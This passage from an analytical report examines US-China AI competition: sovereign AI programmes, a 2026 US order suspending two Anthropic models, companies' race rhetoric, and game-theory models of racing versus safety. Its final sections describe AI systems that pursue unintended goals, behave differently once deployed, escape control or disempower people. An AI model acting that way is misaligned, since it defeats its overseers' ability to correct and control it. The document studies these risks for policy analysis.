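Europe has also postponed the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, the duties for most high-risk systems start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned. Until the duties start, a company has much less reason to redesign its hiring software worldwide to meet them.

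The United States had been pressing Europe to weaken its digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrictions on American chips on countries whose digital regulations he considered discriminatory. That November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to looser European rules. But Europeans also had their own reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and European companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for more time. American pressure probably contributed, but the delay is not clear evidence that the United States can overrule the EU.

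Believers in the first-to-AGI claim could argue that the Brussels effect would disappear when it mattered most. Europe has leverage as long as a company would lose more by leaving Europe than Europe would lose without its product. If AGI could double the speed of drug discovery or run a country's cyber defences, European governments might waive almost any rule to get it. This is a good argument if one company has AGI and no other company is close. But once a second company can offer something similar, Europe can choose the one that accepts its rules.

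The EU is also trying to spread its principles by treaty. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Unlike WAICO, the convention makes human rights central. Its main weakness is that governments unlikely to respect those rights probably won't ratify it.

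### Why governments buy, build and mix

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can run under its own control. Governments want it for many reasons, including AI's poor performance in their own languages, the security of public data, and the fear that a foreign supplier will raise prices or cut them off. Very few could afford to build the whole AI stack, so most choose which layers to own.

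South Korea is stricter than most countries about what counts as its own model. It was willing to depend on American chips, and agreed in 2025 to buy large numbers of them from Nvidia. At the same time, it ran a competition to build a Korean foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt, and wanted the model's parameters to be Korean from the start. In January 2026 the government eliminated the internet company Naver from the competition, partly because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

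France supports Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, and uses its plentiful nuclear power to attract foreign data centres. Canada set aside C$2 billion in 2024, mostly for computing power for its own researchers and companies. In Japan, SoftBank invests heavily in OpenAI and also trains its own Japanese-language models. These countries' spending can be worthwhile even if none of them reaches AGI first. A hospital in Lyon or Osaka benefits from a reliable model that works well in French or Japanese, even if a better one exists in California.

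#### India

India mixes suppliers more deliberately than almost any other large country. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion). The programme subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups, and supports Indian models and datasets. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large language model fluent in Indian languages. The constitution recognises 22 of them, and foreign developers have little commercial reason to serve the smaller ones well.

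At the same time, India is welcoming American companies. Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India. Google's investment is 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. India also bought most of the chips for its own programme from American designers, so its independence is mainly in models and data.

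India joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, but did not join WAICO, China's AI governance body. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* treats this as an example of the strategic choices countries now face. But India also remains in BRICS, and in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, keeping the data in the country.

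The United States wants India to use the American AI stack, while China is asking it to join a Chinese-led community. India has an interest in keeping both options open, because each country is likely to offer better terms if India might choose the other. As The Indian Express notes, India also wants to speak for developing countries itself, so it has little reason to strengthen a Shanghai-based organisation.

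#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has fewer people than London's metropolitan area but a great deal of money and energy. It wants to rely less on oil income, and its national strategy aims to make it a world leader in AI by 2031. To get American chips, its leading AI company, G42, had to sell its investments in Chinese companies and agree to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

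When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus of AI data centres there that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined G42 in a one-gigawatt project on the campus called Stargate UAE. According to the White House, the UAE also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The UAE gets computing power it could not have built alone, and the United States gets investment and a partner with a strong reason to keep American technology away from China.

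The Emirates also build models. Researchers in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models in 2023 and K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, in September 2025. The component that helped disqualify a Korean entry also came from the Qwen family. An Emirati model that is built on a Chinese one and uses American chips is hard to assign to either the American or the Chinese ecosystem.

The UAE's access still depends on decisions in Washington. The November 2026 rule tightened its access to chips. Five months earlier, foreign customers had learned from an American order that they could be cut off from a model much faster than from a shipment of chips.

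### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from both models (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, in Estonian).

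The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

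An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said the government was concerned that users might bypass the safeguards that limited what Fable 5 would do in cybersecurity.

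Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. The company said it had received no detailed written evidence and that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, already known flaws. NDTV Profit's *Explained* quotes the company as calling the order a "misunderstanding" and promising to restore access as soon as possible. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as a reversal of the earlier US policy of spreading American AI as widely as possible.

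Britain gave the clearest official response. Kanishka Narayan, its minister for AI, said that the suspension had affected customers in both Britain and the United States and had raised the issue of technological sovereignty. According to am.ee, he also pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. He did not say that Britain would stop using American models. Xi's complaint about national security a month later could have been about the suspension, but American chip controls had given him grounds for the same complaint for years. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* cited the suspension as a case of technology denial, but that was the newspaper's view, not the Indian government's. There is therefore better evidence that the suspension strengthened an existing argument for independence than that it changed any government's policy.

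The United States had cut off allies as well as rivals, which was still a serious problem for the largest-ecosystem claim. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* had warned in 2025 that closed development would increasingly exclude other governments, including American allies. An ally that cannot count on access to the best model has a reason to keep another one ready.

Narayan's chips would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic held the weights. To be safe from another such order, Britain would need a model it could run on those chips without anyone's permission. It could train one, or download an open-weight model in an afternoon. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

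## How do AI companies use the argument?

American AI companies mostly agree that the United States is racing China, but they ask the government for different things. In early 2025 the Trump administration had to decide what to do with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Four companies took different positions, and each said its own would help America win. Anthropic wanted a tighter rule, with fewer chips available without a licence. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three groups of countries but move more countries into the top one. Microsoft wanted to drop the numerical limits and keep the security requirements. Nvidia called the rule misguided and opposed all of it.

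| Company | What it mainly sells | How it thinks America wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Democracies stay ahead and keep chips from China |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | America builds faster, and its partners build on American AI |
| Nvidia | Chips | Programmers everywhere, including in China, use American chips |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | Other countries adopt American technology first |
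| Meta | Advertising | The best free models are American |

### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and credited the idea to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing than to face a stronger opponent.

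This is the first-to-AGI claim applied to a coalition instead of a single country. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough to start with, so his version requires less than most. But the coalition would need both military superiority and control over access to powerful AI. Nuclear deterrents limit what military superiority could achieve against China or Russia, for the reasons Fearon gives. Offering access works only while other countries cannot get similar AI elsewhere, and a government that can download a slightly older model for free has little reason to change its foreign policy.

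In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's politics. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition could build it first and then lose control of it.

Amodei's support for chip controls follows from the entente. "It is mortgaging our future as a country to sell these chips to China," he said at an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that an American company had made the casings.

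The controls suit Anthropic's business. The company sells no chips and does not offer its Claude models in China, so it loses almost no sales, while the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude lose computing power.

But Anthropic has also held to its position when doing so hurt or risked its finances, so money is probably not its only motive. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and it later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. In January 2026 Amodei attacked Nvidia's sales, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

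Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows a practical problem with the entente. Amodei wants democracies to have the strongest AI-equipped armies, but he and his own government could not agree on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* calls this an apparent attempt to punish the company, and notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

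### OpenAI's long list

OpenAI sent the US government its proposals for the *AI Action Plan* in March 2025. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri). It asked for relief from state AI laws, faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the submission, including in every proposal.

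Competition with China justifies some of these requests better than others. If computing power decides the race, building power stations faster would help. The copyright request is harder to judge. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not, the race would effectively be over. The argument has some merit, since a strict ruling would bind only American developers. But The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its training data, so the company would have wanted the same freedom even without Chinese competitors. Paying for data also does not always make a company fall behind. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, and it remained a leading AI developer.

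Two months after the submission, the company launched OpenAI for Countries. The programme offers to help governments build data centres on their own soil and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the US government. In return, partner countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses Stargate as an example of how companies justify enormous projects by citing the need to stay competitive in the race.

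OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The partnership expands the American AI ecosystem, but it is little evidence that building data centres abroad spreads democratic values.

Altman was making this argument years before ChatGPT. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

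### Nvidia and Microsoft want more customers

Nvidia's argument is about whose software AI researchers use. On an earnings call in May 2025, Jensen Huang said that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". In Nvidia's view, if Washington pushes those researchers from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's, their work will improve Huawei's chips, which Huawei can then sell abroad.

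The argument fits the economics of CUDA. But about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13 per cent, came from China in the financial year to January 2025, so the company had a strong reason to make the argument whether or not it was true.

The argument is weaker as a plan for increasing American power. Chinese dependence on CUDA would give Washington leverage only if it could threaten to cut off the supply, and Nvidia opposes a cutoff. Without that threat, the United States would get revenue, better software and a weaker Huawei, while Chinese developers would get better chips for building AGI. Nvidia, as a chip company, has no special expertise in judging whether that exchange is a good one.

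Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, took a position between Huang's and Amodei's at the Axios event. She said the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but getting an American AI stack "out into the world" was good. Like Nvidia, AMD would profit from selling more chips in China, so commercial interest doesn't fully determine what a chip maker says in public.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the clearest corporate version of the largest-ecosystem claim. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the most important factor in the race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. He cited Huawei's success in selling 5G equipment as a lesson that whoever gets there first, by which he meant whoever signs up the customers first, is difficult to supplant.

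Huawei's history partly supports him. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment but gave them until the end of 2027, so an early supplier can be hard to replace even for a determined government. But Huawei's early sales gave it no control over British policy.

Smith's claim fits cloud computing better than it fits models, because switching cloud providers is expensive. Microsoft sells cloud computing and earns about half of its revenue outside the United States. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved American cloud company could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close allies. Microsoft planned data centres in India and the Gulf, so it had an obvious reason to object. But Smith didn't ask for unrestricted sales, and he accepted security standards that Microsoft would have to pay to meet.

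### Meta and the free American model

Mark Zuckerberg argues for American open models in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He says that the leading AI systems should encode American values and that the best way to achieve this is to distribute them widely. Meta released a family of small open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

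Zuckerberg supports chip controls, which he says have slowed foreign laboratories. But he opposes US restrictions on Chinese open models because he thinks they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies. He would rather improve American models by loosening the rules on training data and distillation, since "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Anthropic and OpenAI have complained about Chinese companies distilling their models. Anthropic says distillation helps China catch up, while Zuckerberg argues that restricting it would make America fall behind. These positions match Anthropic's and Meta's places in the market. Other companies want to copy the answers Anthropic's models give, and Nolan writes that Meta's recent models have fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

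Zuckerberg also writes that competitors copy innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the best model. He therefore thinks delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's leadership at risk.

Zuckerberg's argument is persuasive about customers, because a company with a two-month lead loses half of its time as the best supplier if it has to wait a month. It is much less persuasive about national security. If a lead lasts only two months, China will soon have the same capability whether or not the American company waits. Releasing the weights also gives Chinese developers the model immediately, which shortens the lead he wants to protect.

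A free model does not reliably spread American values abroad, since users can retrain it. The best argument for Meta's policy is that an open American model could still become a market standard.

Meta can afford to give AI models away. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that Meta earns $59.36 billion a quarter from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2024 essay that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta loses few sales by releasing a free model, and doing so makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge for theirs.

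### A study of companies as power brokers

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. Rendall and colleagues cite it as an unpublished paper. Lu also wrote the Transformer article drawn from it, which traces the story, starting in 2017, in newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government. It compares what companies said with the contracts and policies they wanted, and follows people who moved between companies, foundations and government.

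The paper finds that the industry used the race argument to support a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale, which prepares data for training AI, received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The data company Palantir made similar arguments for a larger military AI budget and won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These companies stood to gain financially from the argument, but the Pentagon may still have had good reasons to buy from them.

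Lu and Hashim have their own connections to the people in this story. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic, which its former chief executive joined in 2025. It also funded CSET and RAND, which the study lists among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. Lu discloses these connections and criticises Anthropic and the foundation's grantees along with everyone else, so there is little sign that the money softened her account. But the foundation is known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and readers who think safety rules are mostly a mistake may reasonably want the same evidence from someone else.

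The examples also come from campaigns in which somebody invoked China. Companies in every industry oppose regulation, and most do so without citing a foreign rival. To find out how much the argument adds, a researcher would have to compare these campaigns with similar ones that didn't mention China.

### China in the fight against state laws

Technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation well before the current AI boom. In 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds a gentler version of the argument in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where company witnesses presented American AI as carrying American values. At one of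 these hearings, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

The argument became much more prominent in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. According to Transformer, the bill was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. The campaign's warning about China may therefore not have been the deciding factor.

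The next year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said in Facebook and television advertisements that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws made much the same argument in Congress, but the ban did not pass the Senate.

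China is useful in these campaigns partly because American safety rules don't bind it. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. A safety rule that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally gives none of them an advantage over the others, so a company that argues the rule will make its country lose has to name a competitor the rule doesn't cover.

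The companies and their executives have also spent heavily on politics. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs for state politics.

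Anthropic has funded the side opposing Leading the Future, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's account of the race is compatible with both chip controls and safety rules, while Leading the Future treats much of the same regulation as help for China.

### When an interested party is right

The companies' claims can serve their interests and still be true. Anthropic benefits when DeepSeek cannot buy chips, but DeepSeek's founder has also said that chips are his main constraint. Nvidia benefits when people believe that CUDA locks in its users, and CUDA does lock them in. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, and that evidence exists for both of these claims.

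Some people believed in the race before they made any money from it. Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage in 2014, when none of the big AI companies was selling a chatbot. Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" before he launched his fund. The timing doesn't prove his argument, but it makes the argument harder to dismiss as an advertisement for the fund. Altman's 2017 pitch, by contrast, came with a request for money.

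A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it asks for something that would cost it money. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026). Zuckerberg wants leading laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help fix any weaknesses those models expose. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models.

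A rule that burdens a company can still help it if the rule burdens competitors more, or if the likely alternative is worse. A licence that OpenAI could easily afford might be too expensive for a start-up. Zuckerberg offers early access partly as a substitute for fixed reviews that could delay Meta's releases. Altman did not stick to his proposal. In May 2025, at the same hearing as Smith, he testified that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

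Officials can learn from disagreements between the companies. Anthropic has a strong incentive to find flaws in Nvidia's case for selling chips, and Nvidia has the money and expertise to answer. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia publicly accused it of telling "tall tales".

Officials should be more careful when the companies all agree, because then no large company is paying anyone to find flaws in their position. Nearly every company wants faster permits and more electricity, for example. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, collects praise from Anthropic, Meta, Palantir and the National Mining Association, which said that "the coal fleet is essential to U.S. AI leadership".

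## Does racing make the racers less safe?

Racing makes the racers less safe if safety work takes people, time and computing power that they could use to move faster. A company that spends three months testing a model before it trains the next one finishes the next one three months later. If it badly wants to stop a rival from winning, it may skip the tests, and the rival may skip its own for the same reason. Each then takes a risk it would not have taken without a rival.

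### A model of careless teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

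A safe win is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but any win is then a little more likely to end in disaster. The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could do better by changing its own. If no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, every team chooses

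*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. Teams are less careful when there are more of them and when they dislike one another more. They are more careful when capability varies widely, because cutting precautions then seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their formulas for capabilities between 0 and 2.

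| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* in capability and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so that is the safest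 the leader can be without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can be 80 per cent safe, while a lead of 0.2 allows only 20 per cent.

There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

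The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose their safety level once and can't stop after a warning. It also considers only what teams know about how capable their rivals are. Knowing how careful a rival is could have the opposite effect, as a case with two countries shows.

### Two countries, careful or hasty

The numbers in this illustration are invented, but the payoffs follow the model. Each country works either carefully, with a 90 per cent chance that its AI is safe, or hastily, with a 70 per cent chance. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A hasty country beats a careful one 70 per cent of the time.

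A hasty country with a careful rival wins safely with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, an outcome worth 1 to it. Its rival wins safely with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, an outcome worth 1 − *e* to the hasty country. The hasty country's expected payoff is therefore 0.76 − 0.27*e*. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.9 |
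|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.90 − 0.45*e* | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.76 − 0.27*e* | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.76 − 0.49*e* | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.70 − 0.35*e* | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

If enmity is below about 0.43, each country does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. Between 0.43 and 0.78, each does best by copying the other, so it will be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Above 0.78, each does best by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both countries then hurry, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent. At an enmity of 0.9, each gets a payoff of 0.39, compared with 0.50 if both had been careful.

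In the middle range, the trust a country needs rises quickly. At an enmity of 0.5, it should be careful if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will be careful too. That threshold rises to 43 per cent at 0.6 and 73 per cent at 0.7.

The belief that the winner sets the standard raises *e*. An official who thinks losing would mean paying some royalties and using more Chinese software might put *e* at 0.2. One who agrees with Bessent that there would be "no day after tomorrow" must put it close to 1. The belief can therefore lead a country to trade caution for speed even if the technology hasn't changed. If the belief is false, the country has tripled the risk of disaster to avoid an outcome it could have tolerated.

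An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some evidence that people reason this way. Participants debated what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company did. Their views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so real officials might be more cautious.

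The result also depends on how dangerous haste is. If hasty work were 85 per cent safe, haste would always be best once enmity exceeded about 0.19. If it were 40 per cent safe, care would be best even at an enmity of 1, because a hasty win would hardly be worth having. People who think AI is fairly safe will therefore race at much lower levels of enmity, and a country that underestimates the danger may hurry when it shouldn't.

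### The trap in the case for racing

Above 0.78, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the middle range, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other will. A promise to hold back can therefore work in a trust dilemma if each side is confident the other will keep it, but in a prisoner's dilemma it works only if something punishes cheating.

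RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the benefits of arriving first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war. It suggests that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of risks they all recognise. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone.

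Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as the racers see them. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for a two-sided race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the leader could dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

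With those numbers, though, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their argument holds only if the extra benefits they expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research, make mutual restraint worth more than 3.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. There would be little reason to race without these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make racing self-defeating. An AI that could overwhelm any army would frighten rivals into attacking the project, and would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Even if neither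 happened, whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government.

In one illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still be enough to prevent a race.

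The low threshold comes from valuing a lone victory at only 2. A government that thinks it can avoid war, control the system and keep its democracy would put the value much higher, and might be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational country builds superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and that if it waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would do better to wait if it could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent. The decision therefore depends partly on whether American racing makes China more likely to build it.

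The argument is least relevant to the largest-ecosystem claim. A government that wants the most users for its models doesn't need to rush to build a system that could defeat every army, so it can often avoid the trap and still compete.

### Being overtaken, attacked or disempowered

Rendall and colleagues identify three main risks of racing: a country that starts a race may lose it, a race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

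#### Losing a race that one started

At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. An American sprint could also provoke China into racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that claiming a race is inevitable could bring one about in this way.

The leader might also help its opponent by accident. Spies passed secrets from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and Katzke and Futerman expect a modern version to leak as well. Extreme secrecy could discourage the best researchers from joining, and gathering everything in one place would make the project easier to destroy. Even if secrecy works, they see a danger that China will have more reason to attack because it can't keep up by stealing American research.

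#### Preventive attack

In a preventive attack, a country strikes a rival before the rival becomes too strong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These precedents show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider a preventive attack, but a government can still decide against one.

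Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without much risk of war in only three situations. In the first, its rivals don't realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be little need to beat them. In the second, the country hides its progress, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and huge amounts of electricity. In the third, its rivals expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. They also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

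Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed country over computers that appear to be doing nothing dangerous. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side can see the other's AI entering an intelligence explosion, which would make the danger of war greatest when the leader was closest to winning.

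War could also begin without a deliberate decision to stop a project. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that believes it is falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Because AI is so hard to measure, two governments could each believe they were stronger. Taiwan's chip industry also gives China and the United States something to fight over.

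#### Losing control

An AI system might pursue goals that its developers never intended. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem. Developers reward a system for behaving as they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the system may act differently once people start using it. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system could harm people without hating them, just as people who flood a valley for a dam seldom have anything against the ants they drown.

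Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 expert survey that asked about faster technological progress, 40 per cent of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure includes systems short of superintelligence, so it is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Racing could increase the danger because it moves money and people from safety research to making AI more capable, and encourages secrecy. It could also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a developer gains little from a bad test result if it can't stop without falling too far behind.

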